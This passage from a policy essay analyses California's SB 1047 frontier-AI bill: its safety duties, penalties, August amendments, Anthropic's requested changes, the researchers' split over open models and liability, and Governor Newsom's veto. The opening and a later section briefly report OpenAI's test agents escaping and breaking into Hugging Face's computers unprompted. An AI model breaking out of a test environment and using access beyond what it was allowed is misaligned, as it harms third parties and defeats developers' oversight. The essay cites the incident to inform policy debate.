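SB 1047 would have been hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach, even assuming that OpenAI's agents ran on a covered model. OpenAI was testing the agents, so the duties that came before use and release would probably not have applied, though the duty to set up security and other precautions before training would have. OpenAI would have had to report the escape within 72 hours if it raised the risk of a critical harm. The company could have argued that it didn't, since the damage was nowhere near $500 million, but the reporting rule was meant to catch warnings like agents breaking out of a test and into another company's computers.

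As a check on developers who train in secret, SB 1047 would also have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and method of payment and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's work down.

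The bill's definition of a cluster was too narrow for this purpose. It covered only machines with a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. A developer could reach the same total by running fewer chips for longer. The 20,000 chips in Jack Clark's ten-week estimate have a combined top speed of about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the bill would not have required their owner to check its customers.

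Under the whistleblower rules, employees could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their company was breaking the safety rules. They could also report a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the act to apply. "Employees" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints, give the person who complained monthly updates, and share complaints with uninvolved directors at least every quarter.

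### What a violation could cost

The Attorney General would have enforced the act. Victims could not have sued under it, but they would have kept any claims they had under ordinary law. Employees could have asked a court to protect them from retaliation.

A developer could face a civil penalty only if its violation killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm could be much smaller than a critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation.

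Take a model that needed $200 million of computing power:

| | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in damage |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | 10% × $200 million = $20 million | 4% |
| Later violation | 30% × $200 million = $60 million | 12% |

A first penalty would have been $500 million only if the model had cost $5 billion to train. The penalty alone would also have given a company little reason to be careful, because in the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, the $50 million safeguards would reduce the expected penalty by only $160,000.

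Most of the deterrence therefore had to come from the damages and punitive damages that the Attorney General could also seek. The act set no fixed ceiling on them, but legislators did not explain how a court should calculate them or who would receive the money, so it is hard to know how large they would have been. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm had happened.

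Much would have depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the test that negligence law uses. The bill listed four considerations for a court:

1. how good the developer's protocol was;
2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
3. whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
4. how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks.

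None of these factors was conclusive, so a good protocol would have been useful evidence but would not have guaranteed protection from liability. Comparing a developer with others would have been easier than in an ordinary negligence case, because everyone's protocols would have been public. But if all developers were equally careless, the comparison could have favoured them.

SB 1047 would have voided any contract clause that waived a developer's liability under the act or shifted it to customers in exchange for access to the model. A hospital that accepted a developer's terms, for example, could not have ended up paying for the developer's violation. Courts could also have made affiliated companies pay if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and this would have prevented the state from recovering the money. That would have covered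 a rich company that put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets.

### From the March version to the final text

The March 2024 version centered on a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one, even after other people modified it. The developer would certify this under penalty of perjury and submit the certificate to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology.

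Business groups argued that a developer would have to test a model before calling it safe, but could not train the model until it had called it safe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), rejected this reading. Before training, a developer only had to decide whether it could determine that the model was safe. If it couldn't, it could still train the model, provided that it adopted safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. A determination of safety would have exempted the developer from the bill's other duties, but the committee's staff expected most developers to be unable to make one.

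The objection was stronger against another part of the March version, which required developers to follow all "covered guidance", including industry best practices and standards set by organisations that the bill did not name. Even the committee's broadly sympathetic staff thought this language was arguably too vague.

In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption, which had by then been renamed. Its staff reasoned that if models above the threshold were risky enough to regulate, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. The staff also noted that developers only had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which, by a dictionary definition of the word, sounded like resisting an impulse. The committee replaced this wording with a clear prohibition. Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

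The bill came closest to licensing in one of the amendments proposed in the same analysis. From 2028, the amendment would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model without a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division. According to the analysis's introduction, the bill created no state-sponsored licensing regime. The auditor would have been a private firm, but a developer without the certificate would have been in much the same position as one without a licence. Legislators later dropped the certificate but kept the audits and brought them forward to 2026.

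Legislators weakened the bill most in August. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Legislators removed the reference to perjury, dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

The bill had previously required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. Even a diligent company would have struggled to give that assurance because current tests are limited. Under the final text, a company could instead argue that it had done everything a careful developer would do.

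Legislators also changed when the state could act. Under the March version, the Attorney General could have obtained an injunction or damages only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but penalties did not require either. The August version required harm or an imminent threat for penalties but no longer for injunctions. Calvin thought this made little practical difference to injunctions, because California courts already grant them only for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Legislators also removed the March version's explicit mention of orders to shut down or delete a model.

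The Frontier Model Division's main jobs went to the Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that the June amendments had created. The agency would update the compute thresholds, publish safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors, and the Board had to approve each of these before it took effect. The August amendments enlarged the Board from five members to nine. It would have had:

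- one member from the open-source community and one from the AI industry;
- experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure;
- two academics with expertise in AI;
- two members chosen by the Senate Rules Committee.

No member could have a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated. This was a sensible protection against capture, but people with shares in a frontier developer, who know most about training frontier models, could not serve as the industry's member.

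### Anthropic's part in the amendments

Three weeks before the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It mainly objected that the state could punish a company for an inadequate protocol before anyone was harmed. Anthropic had published the industry's first policy of this kind less than a year earlier. Its leaders had spent months on the policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. From this experience, Anthropic argued that state officials, who had never built frontier models, would probably write rules that were burdensome, ineffective or both.

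Anthropic wanted the state to require every developer to publish a protocol but let each developer decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to produce or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster, even if a criminal had used the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop its product from helping a terrorist plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

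This is a good argument about liability for misuse, and a weaker one for waiting until after a disaster. It relies on the developer being able to pay. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in how the state would regulate Anthropic. It got a good part of what it wanted:

| Anthropic's request | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but another agency and the Board took over its main powers |
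| Narrow enforcement before harm | Penalties need harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions do not |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove mentions of perjury | Adopted |
| Remove uniform public pricing for models and computing power | Adopted |
| Set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million minimum, combined with a compute threshold |
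| Let the agency raise the compute threshold | The agency can update it in either direction |
| Remove customer checks at computing clusters | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to problems with the protocol | Mostly refused, though contractors no longer needed their own reporting systems |

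Calvin said that conversations with academics and open-source developers had also influenced the bill, and complaints from start-ups helped to remove the pricing rule. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now thought that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain, and that companies like itself could manage the burden. It still worried that the rules for auditors could lead to indirect enforcement and that an Attorney General might overuse injunctions.

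Anthropic later judged SB 1047 more harshly. When it endorsed SB 53, which California passed in 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier attempt. That is an odd description of a bill that let developers choose their own tests and that Anthropic had praised in 2024 for requiring flexible policies.

The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure about AI training data, made the opposite complaint in Tech Policy Press, writing that the tech lobby had made the bill ineffective. Amendments did remove the dedicated regulator and the penalties for violations that caused no harm. But the final version required audits and public protocols, which the March version did not, and it had a clearer ban on releasing dangerous models.

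### How close it came to the three remedies

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have received a protocol before training, a signed statement of compliance after release, then yearly updates, audit reports and notices of serious incidents. The bill would not have created a register of frontier models, but an official could have used these filings to work out which companies had covered models and whom to call in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to have key information about data sets, which the bill did not require. The first statement of compliance could have arrived 30 days after the public started using the model.

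The bill would not have required developers to get a licence or any other official approval before releasing a model. Each developer would have decided for itself whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If the Attorney General disagreed, the state would have had to go to court to stop the release, probably knowing less about the model than the company did. This fell short of the scientists' demand that developers show their plans keep risks acceptable. It was consistent with their position on licensing, since they had only asked governments to be ready to license more capable systems later. The Board and the agency would have given California a few officials with relevant expertise, but neither could have approved or refused a model.

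The bill came closest to what the scientists had asked for on liability. It would have held developers to reasonable care rather than strict liability, but it went further than ordinary negligence law clearly does. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree over whether releasing a model can itself be careless. The bill would have settled much of that dispute for catastrophic risks in California, because releasing a model at unreasonable risk would have been a violation. It would also have covered harm from a model that was stolen or used only inside the company, which product liability would miss. But it would not have required developers to insure against catastrophes they could not afford.

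## Why did leading AI researchers split over SB 1047?

Bengio and Russell both supported SB 1047, although it left out most of the tougher measures they had asked the US Senate for in 2023. On 7 August 2024 they joined Hinton and Lessig in writing to Governor Newsom and the leaders of California's legislature. In the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it had no licensing regime and would not require companies to get a government agency's permission to train or deploy a model. Companies would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable even for a catastrophe.

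The four listed the stricter measures that the bill left out partly to make it look mild to politicians who had heard it would drive AI companies out of California. Accepting a bill without licensing or strict liability was also a small concession for them. The 2024 consensus paper, which three of them co-wrote, called only for governments to be ready to license future systems, and it did not call for strict liability. Accepting self-assessment was a bigger concession, especially for Russell, who had told senators that companies should have to demonstrate safety before they sell anything.

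The four accepted it because they expected no binding law otherwise. Congress was gridlocked. In June the Supreme Court had ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so agencies would find it harder to apply old laws to AI. That left the companies' voluntary commitments, which a company can abandon when they become expensive. The consensus paper implies another reason, which the four did not give. A state that may later license AI needs to know who is training large models and how they test them, and SB 1047 would have given California some of that information.

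The four accepted changes to what they had treated as a minimum. They had warned that striking out the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake". Later that month, legislators dropped the proposed regulator and lowered the standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, but the four kept supporting the bill. After the final vote, Senator Wiener's office quoted Hinton in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* as saying that the bill took "a very sensible approach" and that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth".

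Bengio also defended the bill in an article he wrote alone, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), which Fortune published on 15 August and Wiener's office helped to arrange. He praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk, then wrote in the next paragraph that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". The bill would have let developers do roughly that, though an auditor would have checked their work every year and the public could have read most of it.

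### Who signed, and who might gain

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported it, as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, and Hinton, who signed as a former Google employee. The statement is good evidence on feasibility, because people who have worked at these companies know better than most outsiders whether the companies can run such tests. Anyone who still worked at OpenAI was also contradicting their employer, which opposed the bill.

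Academics were divided. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the bill's three sponsors, counted more than 70 academic supporters. A group including Lessig called the bill a "solid step forward" but admitted it did not address every risk.

Researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against SB 1047. They predicted that the bill would do broad economic damage for the sake of "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits", according to CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby. *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto, had 228 signatures by mid-September. Nine signatories listed themselves as professors, including LeCun at New York University and Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia at Berkeley, where Russell also teaches.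 Most of the rest were founders, executives, engineers and investors, and at least four people signed twice.

These numbers are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thought, because researchers with strong opinions are more likely to sign. Wiener's office cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, and 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. But a researcher could hold both views and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill.

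Several leading opponents had money at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who created the image collection that helped start the deep learning boom, had founded World Labs, which had raised $230 million according to Fortune (2024). Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that TIME described as particularly critical of the bill. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its leading models. Ng managed a fund that builds AI start-ups. Stoica and Zaharia signed the petition with their Berkeley titles, but they had also co-founded Databricks, a software company that had released an open model that March.

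Supporters had ties of their own. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Fortune (2024) reported that the center received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for its concern about catastrophic AI risk. Hendrycks had also co-founded a company that sells AI safety tests. After critics complained that the bill would bring it customers, he announced that July that he would give up his stake. Lessig had represented, without pay, OpenAI employees who wanted more freedom to warn the public, which may help explain why the August letter supported whistleblower protections so strongly.

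In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Ng accused some companies with proprietary models of lobbying for regulation to cripple free competitors. This may be true of AI regulation in general, but it is hard to reconcile with SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic worked to weaken. The bill's opponents seem to have had more money at stake than its supporters, which is a good reason to check the opponents' claims against its text.

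### Would it have killed open models?

The fiercest argument was over open models, whose weights anyone can download. In a July post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, LeCun wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". Li (2024) argued in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete.

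Li's claim was already wrong when she published it on 6 August. As TIME reported that week, the bill did not require developers to be able to shut down models that had left their control, and the final text kept that exemption. Bengio's reply pointed this out, as did *Dear Fei-Fei* by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The separate shutdown duty for large data centres would not have affected a student downloading a model.

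The bill might well have led cautious companies to keep their model weights private, which was a better argument against it than the kill switch. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, commented on the veto petition that the open-source community depends on models from large organisations, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to publish weights. The bill's ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model extended to copies that other people had altered, so a company would have had only one chance to assess the risk before publishing the weights. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, said that developers of open software cannot realistically track what other people change.

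Bengio largely conceded this. For open models much more advanced than those of 2024, he wrote, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought it should be demanding because nobody can recall an open model after its release. He cited one that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against the developer's terms. Bengio and his opponents therefore partly agreed about how the bill would affect the most capable open models, but disagreed about whether that effect would be a loss.

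Having fewer open models would certainly have made some research harder. Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener that researchers and regulators can test open models more easily than closed ones. Gonzalez called open models essential for research, including on AI safety. Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and few universities could afford to train a comparable model themselves.

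But researchers would have kept every open model that existed at the time. Lennart Heim told TIME in June 2024 that the bill would cover no existing system. Meta's largest open model that summer took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the threshold. The researchers risked losing some of the next generation of open models, which is presumably why the University of California group objected to exemptions that would protect open models only in the near term.

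Wiener also argued that the bill would reduce risks at their source without unduly burdening open developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The claim about reducing risks is easier to defend than the one about burdens. Someone who adapted an open model for less than $10 million would have had no duties under the act, but the company that published the model would have taken on a risk it could not control.

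### Universities and start-ups

Li predicted that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI. She wrote that it would regulate models that used a certain amount of computing power or cost $100 million, but the final text required both, and she acknowledged that no academic model had reached the threshold. She worried that if governments invested as much in public research as she hoped, universities would eventually train models large enough for the bill to cover.

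The final text addresses some of this. Its duties applied to a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. So it probably would not have covered the University of California, which is part of the state, though it could have covered a private university such as Stanford. The bill would also have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups and the kind of public investment Li wanted, but that part would have taken effect only if legislators later funded it.

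If Stanford spent more than $100 million training a model, it is hard to see why the model would be safer than a company's. A university could reasonably ask for help with the cost of complying, but Li's article did not explain why a university should be exempt from the safety duties.

Start-ups were in a similar position. The August letter dismissed the fear that they would leave California, because very few could afford a covered model and moving their headquarters would not help if they still did business in the state. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that it did not apply to developers spending less than $100 million, apart from some whistleblower protections. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, a small AI company, nevertheless wrote on the veto petition that the company had begun moving its offices out of state. Nous would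 probably have had almost no duties under the bill, but it built on other companies' open models and had reason to worry about the bill's effect on them.

The letter also described SB 1047 as less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. The technology trade association NetChoice replied in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that some of the bill's requirements went further than the EU's AI Act. Both claims about Europe are defensible. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's, and its law also regulates many uses of AI, but SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits that the EU does not require of developers of general-purpose models.

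### Should a developer answer for what others do with its model?

Li objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it, and that no developer, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every use. Ng compared AI with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that the motor's manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so making the manufacturer liable if somebody does would put it in an impossible position. He thought the same was true for makers of computers and pencils.

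Marcus answered that the bill did not require anyone to predict every use. It required reasonable safeguards, which need not always succeed, against a few kinds of extreme harm. The final text supports Marcus. Besides its exception for publicly available information, it excluded harm done by a combination of programs to which the developer's model made no material contribution. If a model repeats a page from a public library's chemistry textbook and a poisoner uses it, neither the developer nor the budding coder would be liable under the act. If a model helps a beginner fix a failing attempt to grow a pathogen, and mass casualties follow, the state could sue the developer, though not the budding coder, and a court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent the harm.

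Ng's claim about guarantees, published on 29 August, would have been fairer before that month's amendments, when the bill still required reasonable assurance. He did acknowledge that some amendments had made the bill "less bad".

The motor comparison is weak for a model that the developer runs itself. As Anthropic argued when it contrasted AI models with laptops, a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also block customers who keep making them. But once a developer publishes the weights, other people can train the refusals away, and the developer has about as much control as the motor's manufacturer. The comparison therefore works best for open models, where it supports Ng's view that a developer cannot police its users, but equally supports Bengio's view that society should be careful about which models it allows companies to publish.

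### Regulating uses instead of models

Ng thought legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, because benefits and harms almost always come from particular applications. Such rules already existed or were on the way. The US Senate passed a bill in July 2024 to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the Federal Trade Commission acted against fake product reviews in August. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist and neuroscientist, likewise urged Newsom to "regulate use cases".

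For many harms, regulating uses of AI is clearly the better approach. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's lending software can run on the same model but fail in different ways, and the officials who already supervise hospitals and banks are likely to notice different problems. Li was right to complain that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes, but California's legislators passed separate bills on deepfakes in the same session. A legislature can therefore regulate some uses of AI and also ask developers to check their largest models for catastrophic risks.

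Rules on how AI is used rely on the threat of punishment, so they are weakest against users who do not care about being punished. A company that posts fake reviews wants to stay in business and may stop if it faces a fine. Someone who wants to release a pathogen is already planning one of the most serious crimes, so another law will make little difference to them, whereas a developer is much easier to influence.

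Rules on the uses of AI also assume that a person chose the use, but nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in 2026. Legislators could have covered that case with a rule on testing agents for hacking ability, which Ng could argue is itself a use, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. Ng suggested studying AI to find its unidentified harms and then targeting the applications that cause them, which works well if the first serious accident is small.

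### Are the risks real?

The answer depends on how likely a very large accident is, and the scientists had little data on this. The University of California group criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and the tests developers use to measure what their models can do. LeCun, responding to Hinton's endorsement of the employees' statement, said that many supporters had a "distorted view" of AI's near-term capabilities, according to VentureBeat. He blamed the employees' inexperience, naivety about how difficult the next steps would be, and inflated opinion of their own companies' lead.

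The four professors conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said "confidently", as people who understood the technology, that the risks were probable and significant enough to justify testing and precautions. Their confidence is weak evidence, because LeCun had won the same prize and disagreed just as confidently. The employees had seen unreleased models that few outsiders could examine, so their worry deserves some weight, though LeCun is right that people often overrate their own employers.

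Both sides agreed that the tests were poor. The opponents concluded that California should not base a law on them, while Bengio, Hinton and Russell had concluded in their 2024 paper that developers should have to show that a model's risks are acceptable. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis quotes a good summary of the dilemma from an international report that Bengio led. Early precautions might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible if capabilities suddenly jump.

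SB 1047 was a fairly modest precaution by that standard, since it required companies to test models and plan for emergencies but did not ban any category of model outright. The Los Angeles Times (2024) took a similar view. It called the objections "not frivolous" and expected further amendments, but urged Newsom to sign, arguing that a veto would suggest governments should do nothing until catastrophic harm occurs.

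### If it's science fiction, why mind?

Some investors had called the dangers science fiction. The four professors replied that if this were true, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable" for reducing them. This argument works against a company that fears only the damages it might pay after a catastrophe, since it would never owe them if the catastrophe were impossible.

The company would still have to pay for the audits, the written protocol and the lawyers. It might also face officials who disagree about what is impossible. Suppose a developer is certain that its new model cannot cause a catastrophe, and a three-month delay to the release would cost it $300 million. The Attorney General could still ask a court to block the release. With some invented figures for the cost of compliance and the chance that the court mistakenly agrees, the developer's expected cost is:

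| | 0.1% chance of a mistaken delay | 5% chance of a mistaken delay |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs $2 million | $2.3 million | $17 million |
| Compliance costs $20 million | $20.3 million | $35 million |

In the top left corner, the professors are right, and a company that complains about $2.3 million on a model that cost hundreds of millions probably has another reason that it isn't disclosing. In the bottom right corner, a company could sincerely believe the risks are fictional and still fight the bill.

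SB 1047 would probably have imposed a fairly light burden, at least on the largest companies. Many had already promised to do much of what it required, and Anthropic told Newsom that it could manage the burden. Ng disagreed, predicting that companies would need "armies of lawyers".

The law's clarity is harder to judge. Most companies could easily have known whether it covered them, but one near the $100 million threshold would have had to estimate the "average market prices" of cloud computing, a phrase NetChoice objected to. "Unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care" were vaguer. Judges apply such terms every day, but usually to activities such as driving and surgery, where they have many earlier cases for comparison.

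Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued on the petition that if a court will judge a company partly by comparing it with its competitors, the safest course is to copy them, and nobody will risk trying a new safety method. The bill gave credit for a protocol that was better than other companies', which weakens the objection. But a company whose safety method failed would still have found an unusual method harder to defend than a standard one.

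The bill's penalties covered harms much smaller than catastrophes. A developer that neglected security could have owed a penalty if thieves stole its model, even if they never hurt anyone. The professors' argument also wrongly assumes that a company could be penalised only for catastrophes it doesn't believe will happen.

That argument also does not address academics' objections. Most academics would never have trained a covered model, so the bill would not have held them accountable for anything. They feared that companies would respond to it by keeping their model weights private, which is a reasonable concern whether or not the risks are real.

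### Was the mistake evident within a year?

The August letter said that removing the bill's basic measures would be a mistake, one that would become "even more evident within a year", when companies released the next generation of models.

The models did become more dangerous by their developers' own account. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In July OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A policy report commissioned by Newsom and co-led by Li had found in June that developers' "own reporting reveals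 concerning capability jumps". Senator Wiener's office quoted those words when promoting the next bill.

It is less clear whether this made the veto of SB 1047 look like a mistake. Nobody had suffered a critical harm by August 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models and added safeguards without a law requiring them to, which an opponent of the bill could count as a success for voluntary commitments. Neither company published how much computing power it had used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bill would have covered these models. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, the state could not have imposed its main penalties for anything that happened before January 2026.

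A voluntary system depends on every leading developer choosing to take part. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models in the world, without publishing a safety report at launch, and researchers at rival companies publicly criticised it. The four professors had argued that companies under competitive pressure would not all keep their promises, and xAI's release was a small example. SB 1047 would have required any developer it covered to publish a safety protocol.

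The employees LeCun called naive predicted the pace of AI better than he did. He thought they had underestimated how difficult the next steps would be, but progress did not stall there. In September 2026 OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale, according to another release from Senator Wiener's office. The employees' better prediction did not settle how much California should restrict open models to guard against the danger.

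## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and did the scientists' support count?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to how the bill identified dangerous models and to the evidence behind it, but he agreed with the scientists that California should act before a catastrophe.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by large majorities before it reached Governor Newsom. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May and approved the amended bill by 30 to 9 on 29 August, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Senator Wiener's office had announced an early count of 29 to 9 for the August Senate vote.

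Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 of the 80 seats in the Assembly and 27 of the 40 in the Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with more than two-thirds, but its Assembly vote was six short, with 15 members not voting. The bill's history ends with the veto still awaiting consideration.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to this particular bill but rejected several of its opponents' arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he thought California might well need its own law if Congress did nothing.

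Newsom thought the key question was whether a law should regulate models based on their cost and computing power or on their actual risks. He warned that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

The point about small models is an argument for a wider law. SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained on virus genomes for $5 million, even if it became very good at redesigning them. Legislators could have added a lower threshold for such models, as President Biden had done in Executive Order 14110, which set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one. But a wider law would also have reached more start-ups and universities, which the bill's opponents wanted to protect, and Newsom warned in the same passage against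 curtailing innovation.

Acting on his objection to any use of size and cost could make the law wider or narrower. A law based on actual risk would cover the virus model and exempt a $300 million model that turned out to be harmless, but someone would have to test both models to learn which was dangerous. SB 1047 used its thresholds to decide who had to run the tests, much as Heim and Koessler had recommended. The safeguards a developer then needed depended on the risks it found.

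In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill as one that "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true, since a poor threshold can miss dangerous models and burden safe ones at the same time. Newsom also had a point about adaptability. State officials could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million training-cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less than that would have escaped the law until legislators amended it. The veto, however, left the more expensive models uncovered too.

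Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This is an argument for a narrower law, or for the rules on particular uses that Ng wanted.

Newsom's description of the bill was also misleading. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill. The model's developer would have had duties, because someone who stole the model could use it for other purposes. Newsom had just signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Where a model is used matters much more for harms such as deepfakes than for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

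Finally, Newsom objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't explain what that analysis would contain or how much evidence would be enough. He pointed instead to risk studies by state agencies and to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing.

The scientists admitted that the evidence of catastrophic risk was thin, but SB 1047 would have produced more evidence by requiring developers to record their tests, hire auditors and report incidents. The federal work was also less dependable than Newsom implied, since President Trump revoked Biden's order less than four months after the veto.

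Newsom did not mention open models or developers' liability for misuse, although researchers had argued fiercely about both. He also did not name any scientist on either side.

### The campaign for a veto

Newsom had been more open about the economic stakes two weeks earlier, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom says he's concerned about chilling effect of AI bill* (2024), and said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He was on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Newsom also began his argument in the veto message with the economy, writing that California is home to 32 of the world's 50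 leading AI companies.

Those companies and their investors lobbied hard against the bill. OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws, and warned that businesses might leave California. Meta and Google also opposed the bill. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday party during the pandemic, in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, lobbied formally in California for the first time, hiring a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Both firms claimed to speak for small companies, but both had invested in OpenAI.

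Trade groups supplied many of the arguments against the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called its requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). NetChoice and seven other organisations wrote that the harms were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song with the words "veto the chains that hold us down".

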